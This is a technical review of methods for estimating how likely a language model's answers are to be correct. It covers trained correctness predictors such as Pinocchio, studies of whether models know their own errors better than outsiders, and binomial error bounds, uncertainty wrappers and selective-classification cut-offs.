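ConfidNet was best on all three sets, but only by 0.01 or less. Corbière and colleagues found that training it on right-or-wrong labels worked less well. They suggest that p_y contains more information than a label, which matters most when the classifier makes few errors. ConfidNet's output still needs recalibration, because it is not a probability of being right. For example, if a classifier gave 0.6 to the correct class every time, it would never make a mistake, yet a perfect ConfidNet would output 0.6 for every prediction.

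ConfidNet also requires the classifier's internal activations, whereas APRICOT was designed for language models that return only text. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) describes APRICOT as an auxiliary model that predicts confidence solely from the language model's input and output text.

APRICOT did badly in the one independent test considered here. Mbacke and colleagues trained it with its default settings on answers from three GPT-4.1 models to four sets of questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.54, about the same as guessing, and its ECE reached 0.966. An ECE that high means the predictor gave almost no confidence to answers that were almost all right, or almost full confidence to answers that were almost all wrong. A model trained on labels from the same task should not be that far off, so the training probably failed. Mbacke and colleagues acknowledge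 that tuning would probably have helped. Since later predictors with the same kind of input worked well, this result is weak evidence about the idea itself.

### Combining scores with the record on similar questions

The method that Mbacke and colleagues published in August 2026 avoids training a language model. It works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled sample into a training set and a reference set, keeping other questions aside for testing.
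2. For each training question, compute whatever scores are available, such as stated confidence or semantic entropy.
3. Use an embedding model to turn each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. Find the 20 questions in the reference set that are most similar to the training question. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u·v/(|u||v|).
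5. Record whether the first model answered each of the 20 correctly and how similar each one is, along with the mean and standard deviation of both. This gives 44 features.
6. Train a small classifier to predict correctness from the scores and these features, then adjust its output by temperature scaling.

For a new answer, the estimator computes the same scores and features and feeds them to the classifier. If a model outputs a confidence of 0.95 but answered only nine of the 20 most similar questions correctly, the classifier can lower that confidence by an amount that depends on how informative each feature was in training.

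Mbacke and colleagues tried logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models. It includes the best of three semantic scores, which were computed from 21 answers to each question.

| Questions | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, best semantic score | AUROC, combined | ECE, stated confidence with temperature scaling | ECE, combined |
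| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.183 | 0.040 |

The combined method had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. On average, it beat the better single score by about 0.03. That figure may slightly overstate the gain, because it uses whichever of the two classifiers did better. The combined method's ECE never exceeded 0.04, while the ECE of temperature scaling alone was sometimes lower and sometimes much higher.

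Combining the scores also protects against choosing the wrong one. Stated confidence was best on SciQ and a semantic score was best on SimpleQA, which someone estimating confidence would not know in advance.

Most of the improvement seems to come from combining scores rather than from the record on similar questions. With only stated confidence and the 44 features, the classifier's AUROC was on average about 0.015 higher than that of stated confidence alone. On SimpleQA with GPT-4.1 it reached 0.667, well below the full version's 0.782. This smaller version needs no repeated answers, so it is still useful to someone who already has the labels. The record helps only if the reference set contains closely similar questions, and the classifier has to be retrained for each new kind of use.

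### One predictor for many models

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, ICML 2026) found no reliable advantage in having a model judge its own answers. If any capable model can judge them, one predictor may be able to serve many models and learn from all their mistakes. The paper also tested this shared predictor.

Eight open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters answered the questions in MMLU, and another model marked their answers against the reference answers. Qwen3-8B was then trained to reply "yes" or "no" to whether an answer was right, given the question, the answer and the name of the model that produced it. The probability it assigns to "yes" is the confidence estimate. For comparison, a separate copy of Qwen3-8B was trained for each of the eight models, using only that model's answers.

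The table shows how well different methods predicted the correctness of two of the models.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, ECE | Gemma 3 27B, AUROC | Gemma 3 27B, ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "yes" without training | 0.807 | 0.219 | 0.707 | 0.197 |
| Probability stated by Qwen3-32B | 0.833 | 0.161 | 0.725 | 0.166 |
| The same, with five similar past cases in the prompt | 0.862 | 0.103 | 0.796 | 0.119 |
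| Predictor trained on one model's answers | 0.857 | 0.017 | 0.811 | 0.037 |
| Predictor trained on eight models' answers | 0.890 | 0.023 | 0.865 | 0.029 |

Averaged over all eight models, the general predictor had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.825 for the separate predictors. Both had an ECE of about 0.025. The two approaches had the same total amount of training, so each separate predictor saw about 10,000 answers and the general one saw about 80,000. Part of the advantage may therefore come from having more data. Training a separate predictor for longer did not close the gap, but that only repeats the same answers. Marked answers from other models are therefore useful to a customer, including ones left over from earlier purchases.

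If a user of Llama 3 70B wants at most 5 per cent of accepted answers to be wrong, the general predictor allows 30.0 per cent more coverage than Llama's own probabilities, and 10.8 per cent more than a predictor trained only on Llama's answers.

An estimator who cannot train a model can use the method in the third row of the table. It retrieves the five most similar marked cases and puts them in the prompt of a larger model, which reasons about them before stating a probability. This took about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with 0.125 seconds for the trained predictor, and the probabilities still needed recalibration. The method did not help the smaller Qwen3-8B.

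The general predictor also worked on models that were not in its training data. For Phi-3-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.876 and an ECE of 0.017, better than the 0.853 and 0.026 of a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. For Qwen3-32B, the two predictors were about equal.

The predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on MMLU generalized less well when they applied it to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers.

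| Predictor tested on TriviaQA | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on one model's TriviaQA answers | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on eight models' MMLU answers | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same, recalibrated on 5 per cent of TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The predictor ranked answers equally well on the other set of questions, but its probabilities were less well calibrated there. Recalibrating with roughly 700 labels removed most of this error, whereas training a new predictor takes about 10,000. Training on both sets of questions raised AUROC slightly further on each but did not always improve calibration.

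Log loss does not guarantee calibration in practice, even on familiar questions. Xiao and colleagues found that calibration depended heavily on batch size, the number of examples processed before each update to the model. ECE was 0.146 with one example per batch, 0.025 with 16 and 0.102 with 128. The version with the worst ECE was also the most accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones, so choosing a predictor by accuracy alone would have selected it.

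### Pinocchio

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) applies the method to newer commercial models. A predictor needs examples of both right and wrong answers, but these models make few mistakes on standard tests. The researchers therefore used 20 benchmarks (public test sets) on which strong models get between 20 and 80 per cent right. Eleven of the benchmarks include images.

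The training data consists of 32,419 answers from four strong models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3) and three weaker ones (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B). Refusals and empty answers count as wrong. GPT-5-mini graded the answers on five benchmarks, and answers on the others were graded by matching them against reference answers. The split between training and test data keeps all answers to the same question together.

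Pinocchio is a version of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts text and images. Its input is the names of the benchmark and the model that answered, the first 1,500 characters of the question, the first 800 of the answer, and any image. It chooses between "(i) No" and "(ii) Yes", and the confidence estimate is the softmax probability of "Yes".

Each estimate takes about a tenth of a second. A text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters ranked answers about as well as the main version with 8 billion. Adding training data helped much more than enlarging the predictor, although 5,000 examples were enough to reach 96 per cent of the full performance.

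The main test used 1,953 answers to new questions from the same benchmarks.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence combined with answer length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5-mini asked for a probability | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
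| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio separates right answers from wrong ones much better than any of the simple methods, but its ECE is at least three times that of recalibrated stated confidence. Judging by the Brier scores, the better separation matters more than the worse calibration. About 53 per cent of the answers were right, so reporting 0.53 for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.249, and recalibrated stated confidence barely improves on that. It is well calibrated mainly because its estimates carry little information about which answers are right. Pinocchio's calibration error is also easier to fix. Refitting it on 100 labels per model, with either Platt scaling or isotonic regression, lowered its average ECE from 0.103 to 0.064.

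Jev is a commercial decision model that gives probabilities without being trained on the task. On the text questions, it had an AUROC of 0.666, compared with 0.868 for Pinocchio on the same answers. Jev also gave different probabilities when it received the same request again.

The per-model breakdown of this test lists only GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. Of the simple methods, Hayes and colleagues reran only answer length on the newer models. On the four strong models, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.856 and its ECE 0.131, but nobody knows how much better that is than those models' stated confidence. Some recent models state their confidence quite well, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues found, so the gap could be smaller.

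Hayes and colleagues also tested two methods that use a surrogate, a model that the estimator can query freely and whose confidence stands in for that of the model under test. Xiao and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which untrained Llama models sometimes predicted the correctness of GPT's answers better than GPT's own stated confidence did. Hayes and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B each text question five times and used its semantic entropy and self-consistency to score the other models' answers, but both scores had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The surrogate was much weaker than the other models, and the questions were hard even for them, so its uncertainty was probably a poor guide to theirs.

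Sampling the model under test did no better on these questions. With ten answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476 on 700 hard questions, compared with 0.811 for Pinocchio. Sampling 40 answers per question did not improve its score. The same sampling procedure reached 0.740 on TriviaQA, so the method was working. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the model often repeats the same wrong line of reasoning, and that the tool that groups answers by meaning cannot handle answers several paragraphs long.

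### Pinocchio on unseen models

Hayes and colleagues also tested Pinocchio on 13 models whose answers it had not seen, without giving it the models' names. The average AUROC was 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 380 answers from GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Pinocchio was trained, the AUROC was 0.804. This is encouraging for an outsider, because a provider can replace a model long before a customer has graded thousands of its answers.

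The weaker models in the training data were important. A version trained only on the four strong models had an average AUROC of 0.649 on 11 of the unseen models. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised this to 0.778, and adding the other two raised it to 0.814. Many of the unseen models are small or old, so their answers probably look more like those of the weaker training models. The additions also enlarged the training set, which may account for part of the gain.

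The probabilities transferred much less well than the ranking. On four unseen open models, the ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30 before refitting.

| Unseen model | AUROC | ECE as released | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
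| Granite 4.1 30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

Each refit used 100 labels, and the results are averages over 25 random choices of those labels. Customers should therefore treat a ready-made predictor's output as a score rather than a probability until they have recalibrated it on their own cases, which is well worth the effort of labeling 100 of them.

Correctness is harder to predict on new subjects than for new models. When Hayes and colleagues left five benchmarks at a time out of training, AUROC was 0.875 on those and 0.877 on the rest, but similar benchmarks usually remained in the training data. When they left out a whole domain, ECE on it was 0.271. Platt scaling on about 100 labels lowered this to 0.050, but ranking on the domain was also worse than on unseen models.

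### Difficulty, style or truth

A correctness predictor can achieve a high AUROC by identifying hard questions, by using cues in how answers are written, or by distinguishing true answers from false ones. A predictor that only identifies hard questions is of little use when all the questions are about equally hard.

Difficulty explains a large part of Pinocchio's results. The models' accuracy on the 20 benchmarks ranged from 17 to 88 per cent. Based on the paper's figures for each benchmark, a predictor that reported only the average accuracy on a question's benchmark would have an AUROC of about 0.75, well above the 0.649 of the best simple method, which did not have this information. Removing the names of the benchmark and the model from Pinocchio's input lowered its AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813, and removing only the model's name lowered it to 0.850. Even without the names, a question's wording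 often reveals its benchmark.

The comparison with repeated sampling has the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 2 to 53 per cent across the seven benchmarks used there, so using each benchmark's accuracy as the confidence estimate for all its questions would give an AUROC of 0.81, the same as Pinocchio's. Within single benchmarks, Pinocchio still did better than semantic entropy, averaging about 0.75 against about 0.47, although some of the figures rest on only two or three right answers.

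For a customer with one kind of question, the results on individual benchmarks are more useful than the average. In the main test, the average was 0.793, but results ranged from 0.958 on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of reasoning and coding questions, down to 0.557 on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The result on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 0.653.

Xiao and colleagues measured the contribution of the answer more directly, by training predictors on different parts of the input. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU:

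| Input | Trained on one model | Trained on eight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and the letter of the chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and the full answer | 0.857 | 0.890 |

A single letter has no style, so the gain in the second row comes mostly from the predictor's own ability to identify the right option. The gain in the third row comes from the wording and the explanation, and could reflect style, mistakes that the predictor detects in the explanation, or both. Hiding the name of the model that answered lowered the 0.852 only to 0.847.

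Pinocchio also uses the answer to some extent. Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others incorrectly. Within each question, Pinocchio ranked the right answers above the wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.726, where a predictor that ignored the answer would get 0.5. It might have done this by favouring the stronger models, so the researchers also paired answers with the names of other models, and the AUROC was still 0.705. This rules out the name as the explanation, but an answer's style might still reveal which model wrote it.

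In another test, they deleted the question and left the answer, which lowered the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.805. They conclude that most of the signal is in the answer, but this is too strong because the input still named the benchmark, and knowing the benchmark alone gives an AUROC of about 0.75.

Simple features of style don't explain much of Pinocchio's performance. Answer length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.57. Adding or removing phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" changed Pinocchio's AUROC by less than 0.02 (the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures). Cutting answers to their first 200 characters lowered the AUROC to 0.790, so Pinocchio uses more than the opening words.

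Pinocchio also seems to estimate confidence without verifying answers in any depth. The version with 0.8 billion parameters is unlikely to be able to answer questions that the strongest models get wrong, yet it ranked text answers about as well as the larger version. When Hayes and colleagues used Pinocchio to judge single steps of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.53. Its most confident mistakes were mainly on questions about images, where the answer sounded plausible but did not match the picture. On Humanity's Last Exam, where few answers are right, it gave at least half of the right ones a confidence below 0.2. A user who discarded answers with such low confidence would lose the right answers that are hardest to get elsewhere.

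An estimator can test a predictor for a particular use by grading a sample of answers, grouping the questions by type, and using each group's share of right answers as a baseline. If the predictor barely beats that baseline, a table of past accuracy by question type will work nearly as well with less effort. For a user choosing between competing answers, the within-question AUROC of 0.726 is a more realistic expectation than 0.863.

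## Whether a model knows more about its own errors than an outsider

The predictors in the previous section judge other models' answers. They could be at a disadvantage if the model that answered has information about its own errors that nobody else can get from the question and the answer. Researchers call this privileged knowledge. If models have a lot of it, a provider can always make better estimates than an outsider, and internal access is worth paying for.

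A fair test gives the model and an outsider the same questions and labels, and compares how well each predicts the model's correctness. It also has to allow for general ability, because a strong model may predict everyone's errors well, including its own. With two models A and B, this takes all four pairings. If AUROC(A→B) measures how well A predicts B's correctness, then

self-advantage = ½ [AUROC(A→A) − AUROC(B→A) + AUROC(B→B) − AUROC(A→B)].

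If A is better than B by the same margin on both targets, the margin cancels and the self-advantage is zero.

### The case for self-knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to output P(IK), the probability that they would answer a question correctly, before giving any answer. Models trained only on trivia gave scores that partly separated the arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions they could answer from those they couldn't, though the scores were poorly calibrated on these questions. The scores also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question or a useful hint for a mathematics problem.

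A model can therefore learn to predict its own success, but an outsider might learn to predict it too. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that P(IK) may measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, they compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. The models also generalised slightly better when trained on their own record of right and wrong answers than on the other model's.

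The best-known evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would continue a number sequence with an even number. It also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting its own behaviour than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. The advantage disappeared on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story.

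*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences in training may by themselves make one model harder for another to predict. Even if Binder and colleagues are right, their result may not extend to errors. A model could predict its own output by computing the answer internally and reporting a property of it, but whether that answer is correct also depends on the world. Being able to predict that it will answer "Sydney" does not give a model evidence that Sydney is wrong.

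Two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether a model knows more about its own behaviour than an outsider does. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to explain their decisions, then had other models use the explanations to predict the original models' decisions in similar cases. The explanations removed 11 to 37 per cent of the prediction errors, and they helped more than explanations written by stronger models that had made the same decision. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models and model variants how often they would do things such as abandon a right answer under pressure. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with its behaviour. When the same model was asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation with its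 own behaviour was 0.28.

One of Blandfort and Pawar's nine tests does concern correctness, since it measures how a model's accuracy varies between subjects. The models' predictions of their own accuracy correlated at 0.43 with their actual accuracy, while the average accuracy of the other models correlated at 0.83. Only about 4 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model, so self-knowledge could add very little. These results are for whole subjects, though, and an estimator needs to judge single answers.

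### Two models judging each other

Xiao and colleagues ran the four-way comparison on single answers, using Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. The two models have the same depth and width, so training should affect them similarly. The researchers trained each model to predict its own correctness on MMLU and, in a separate run, the other's. They did this once with only the question as input and once with the answer included.

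| Predictor and target | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen predicting Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicting Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen predicting Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama predicting Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Self-advantage | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy instead. Given only the question, Llama correctly predicted whether its own answer was right 77.6 per cent of the time, and Qwen did so for Llama's answers 78.2 per cent of the time. But Llama answers 78.3 per cent of MMLU correctly, so always predicting "right" would do just as well. AUROC is more informative here, and it supports nearly the same conclusion.

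With only the question as input, the self-advantage is too small to distinguish from zero, because each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01. It may not be exactly zero, since it is also slightly positive for the paper's two pairs of smaller models, at about 0.01 and 0.005. That would fit the small effects that Kadavath and colleagues found.

When the predictor can see the answer, Qwen better predicts whether each model's answers are correct, and its lead is larger on Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5 per cent of MMLU questions correctly. Another likely factor is that a model tends to accept its own mistakes, as already seen with P(True), while an outsider may not accept them.

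The same pattern appears without any training. Five smaller models each judged the answers of all five, and Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model. Its AUROC was between 0.819 and 0.844 on the other four models' answers and 0.794 on its own. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.587 on its own answers, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.822 on the same answers. After adjusting for how good each judge was and how predictable each target was, the models' AUROC was about 0.01 lower on their own answers than expected.

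### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons like these hide private information because models tend to get the same questions right. In their tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics problems.

Suppose models A and B are either both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions, and a signal inside B shows perfectly whether B is right. That signal contains nothing specific to A, but it would correctly predict whether A is right on those 800 questions. A signal inside A that shows whether A is right could therefore look hardly better overall, even though the signal from B would be wrong about A on all of the other 200 questions.

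The experiment used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each question, the researchers recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last word of the question. They then trained a probe, a logistic regression, to predict from these numbers whether a particular model would answer correctly. A self-probe uses the activations of the model that answers, and an external probe uses those of another model. The researchers trained the probes on all kinds of questions, but ran some of the tests only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

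On the full test sets, external probes matched self-probes in mathematics for all three models and in factual recall for two of them. For the third, Gemma-2-9B, the self-probe's AUROC on factual questions was about 0.02 higher. But Gemma's activations were also the best for predicting the other models' errors, which suggests that they are more informative in general rather than that Gemma has self-knowledge.

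On the questions where the models disagreed, self-probes were better in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. The paper puts the gain at about 5 per cent, which is a share of the remaining room for improvement:

gain = (AUROC of self-probe − AUROC of best external probe) / (1 − AUROC of best external probe).

In a follow-up that added the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model to the external probes, the gains for the original three models were between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain was 0.034, or 6.8 per cent of the remaining room. These two figures imply AUROCs of about 0.50 for the external probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. In all nine cases the implied AUROC of the self-probe was between about 0.50 and 0.57, so even a model's own activations said little about which of these questions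 it would get right. (These are averages over layers. Using the best layer raised the largest gain to 0.081.)

Selecting these questions also puts the external probe at a disadvantage. Whatever it has learned about its own model's success now misleads it, as in the example of the 200 questions, so some of the gap may come from this effect and not from private information in the model that answered. A user can't select these questions in advance, because that requires knowing which answers are right. The full test set therefore gives a better idea of what an outsider would lose in practice.

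In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage even where the models disagreed, and on one set of school-level word problems external probes were usually better. In factual recall, self-probes had no advantage in the early layers, but one emerged and grew with depth. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the subjects differ because recalling a fact depends on what the particular model has stored, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself. This explanation seems plausible, though the experiment shows only a correlation.

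Much of what the probes detect is also the model's familiarity with the topic. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54 to 75 per cent of their above-chance performance. An outsider can learn part of this familiarity from the model's past results, for example that it does badly on questions about minor football leagues.

### Predicting success before there is an answer

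In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) tested whether one model can predict another's success from the question and the available evidence alone. They used two sets of medical cases and a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Each problem appeared several times with different parts of the evidence. The answering model gave ten answers to each version, and the researchers trained an estimator to predict the share that were right.

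Their main experiments trained a copy of each model to predict that model's own success. The gains from training suggest that users can learn little from a model's untrained confidence. In one case, a newborn's symptoms and X-ray suggested a blocked bowel, but only a biopsy could establish the cause. Without the biopsy, Qwen3.5-9B was right in four of ten attempts, yet before training it gave a probability of 0.99 that the evidence was sufficient. After training, it gave 0.51 without the biopsy and 0.97 with it.

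They then trained Qwen models of three sizes to predict the success of Kimi K2.6, a model from another developer, without showing them its answers. The 27-billion-parameter version matched or beat the Brier score of a copy of Kimi trained to predict itself on all three sets. The 4-billion-parameter version's estimates were much worse than Kimi's own.

The larger Qwen model managed this although it was less accurate than Kimi on two of the three sets and about as accurate on the third, which makes the outsider's superior knowledge a less plausible explanation for the result. But each test set contained only 60 to 80 problems, so a small advantage for Kimi could have gone undetected. Kimi also answered with its reasoning switched off, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length.

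The failure of the 4-billion-parameter version suggests that an outside estimator must be capable enough to recognise what a problem requires. The smallest version of the correctness predictor Pinocchio did about as well as the largest, but its task was easier in one respect because it could read the answer.

### Choosing an estimator with and without internal access

An estimator that can see only a model's text probably loses little by not being that model. The estimates should come from a capable model that is trained on a labelled sample, if there are enough labels, and shown the answer as well as the question. If training is impossible, asking an equally capable model from another developer to check the answer is usually better than asking the original model. The original model's stated confidence can still be one of several inputs, since it takes almost no extra effort to get.

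An outsider can also run an open model on the same questions and train a probe on that model's activations, which doesn't require the provider's cooperation. In the tests by Ashuach and colleagues, such probes mostly matched self-probes on the full test sets. However, each set had about 1,000 to 10,000 marked questions, more than many customers have.

Asking a model the same question several times may also reveal some of the private information, since the answers tend to vary when the model has not stored the fact. The comparisons above did not give the outsider repeated answers, so they may overstate how much information is available only from inside the model.

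The likely benefit of internal activations to an estimator depends on the task. For mathematics, there is no evidence that they are worth paying for. For factual recall, it is reasonable to expect a gain of about 0.02 in AUROC, though the gain may be zero. An estimator can check by fitting the same predictor with and without activations from the middle and later layers, where the advantage appeared, and comparing the two on the same held-out answers. A difference of 0.02 is hard to detect with 1,000 labelled answers, so a customer with fewer should spend the money on labels first. The published probe results cover models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models could differ.

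## Estimates that carry a statistical guarantee

The confidence estimates described so far are best guesses. Someone who has to show that a car or a clinic is safe enough needs an upper limit on the error rate and a statement of how often such limits turn out too low. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) names two ways to get such a limit without access to the model's internals, uncertainty wrappers and conformal prediction. A cut-off on an ordinary score can also provide a similar limit. All three limits hold even if the model or the score is poor, but a poor score may make the limit too high to be useful or leave the user with few usable answers.

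### Bounding an error rate from a count

Suppose a labelled sample contains n independent cases of some kind, and the model got k of them wrong. The observed rate k/n may be below the true rate by luck. To allow for this, the estimator looks for the error rate b at which a sample with k or fewer errors would have only a small probability δ:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. Statisticians call b the Clopper–Pearson upper bound and 1 − δ its confidence level. With a confidence level of 99.9 per cent, at most one sample in 1,000 gives a bound below the true error rate.

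If the sample contains no errors, only the term for j = 0 remains, so (1 − b)^n = δ and

b = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For 200 error-free cases and δ = 0.001, b is 1 − 0.001^(1/200), or 3.4 per cent. One error among the 200 raises b to 4.5 per cent. To lower b to 1 per cent, n must be at least ln 0.001/ln 0.99 = 687.3, so the estimator needs 688 cases without an error. At 95 per cent confidence, 299 would be enough.

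### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper applies this bound separately to groups of cases that share conditions such as blur or darkness. The method comes largely from Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how to build one:

1. List conditions that could plausibly cause errors, and measure them for each past case. A rain sensor can supply one, or a small network that detects rain in the picture.
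2. Train a decision tree to separate right predictions from wrong ones by these conditions. It might first split the cases by distance from the camera, then split the distant ones by darkness.
3. Run a second labelled sample, which played no part in growing the tree, through it and count the errors in each leaf (a final group).
4. Report the upper bound on each leaf's error rate for every new case that falls into that leaf.

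A separate check estimates the probability that the model is operating outside its intended scope, for example because the car has left the country whose road signs the model was trained on.

The wrapper needs only the inputs and a record of which predictions were right, so an outsider can build one for a model that returns just a label. Its output is deliberately pessimistic. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) defines certainty as a lower bound on the probability of being correct, at a stated confidence level. A leaf with 200 right predictions out of 200 therefore gets a certainty of 0.966, although the best guess would be close to 1.

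The most detailed results come from traffic signs. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues used 1,307 series of photographs, each showing one German sign as a car approached it. They added nine kinds of degradation, including rain, haze and a dirty lens, in combinations based on weather records and street locations. Every leaf of the decision tree had to contain at least 200 cases, and they computed its bound at a confidence level of 99.9 per cent.

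The classifier was wrong on 7.9 per cent of the images. A majority vote over the images of a sign seen so far lowered the error rate to 5.6 per cent on average, and to 3.7 per cent by the tenth image. A wrapper for the vote could also use facts about the series, such as the share of images whose classification matched the current result. It gave its lowest bound, 0.72 per cent, to 65.9 per cent of cases. That bound was less than half the lowest bound from a wrapper that used one image at a time, and it applied to nearly twice as many cases. The Brier score fell from 0.066 to 0.036, partly because the votes were more accurate.

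Groß and colleagues found that multiplying the error probabilities of the separate images gives overconfident estimates almost everywhere on the scale. Two images that each had a 5 per cent chance of error would get a combined chance of 0.25 per cent, but errors within a series are far from independent, because whatever makes the model misread a sign in one image is usually still there in the next.

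The same dependence weakens their own guarantee. The binomial bound assumes independent cases, but the sample used to compute it showed only 392 physical signs, each in 28 simulated settings with ten images per setting. If the predictions for each sign were either all right or all wrong, the sample would amount to 392 independent cases, and the bound could not be lower than 1.7 per cent even with no errors. The dependence is probably only partial, since the weather differed between settings. The wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence on separate test signs, so 0.72 per cent may well be a true upper limit, but the stated 99.9 per cent confidence in it is too high.

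The confidence level also applies to each leaf separately. With 50 leaves at 99.9 per cent each, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 5 per cent. Having 99.9 per cent confidence in all 50 bounds at once requires δ = 0.001/50 for each leaf, which raises the bound for 200 error-free cases from 3.4 to 5.3 per cent.

Every case in a leaf gets the same uncertainty estimate, and a tiny change in one condition can move a case into another leaf. In a tree for pedestrian detection, the estimate might jump when the distance goes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother replacements for the tree. Random forests looked most promising on the Brier score, but all five were harder to interpret and slower to run. A safety engineer can read a single tree and object to a split that makes no sense, which is probably worth more than smoother estimates.

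### Cut-offs with a bounded error rate

Many users don't need a number for each prediction. They want to use the predictions above some cut-off and be sure that few of those are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose the cut-off so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among used predictions is no higher than a limit r. The score can be anything that ranks predictions. Their procedure is a binary search:

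1. Sort the m labelled predictions by score and take the middle score as the cut-off.
2. Count the predictions at or above the cut-off and the errors among them, and compute the binomial bound. Use δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ, because the search will try ⌈log₂ m⌉ cut-offs and each is another chance to be misled.
3. If the bound is below r, try a lower cut-off, which lets the system use more predictions. Otherwise try a higher one.
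4. Repeat until the search ends, and report the final cut-off with its bound.

The invented sample of 1,000 answers has only three possible cut-offs, so an estimator can test them all, using δ = 0.05/3 for each.

| Cut-off | Answers used | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 600 | 60 | 10% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 180 | 20% | 23% |
| 0.40 | 1,000 | 230 | 23% | 26% |

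A user with a limit of 15 per cent can use the answers at 0.95. A user with a limit of 10 per cent can't use any, although the observed rate is exactly 10 per cent. With a tenth as many labels and the same shares, the bound for the answers at 0.95 would be about 21 per cent.

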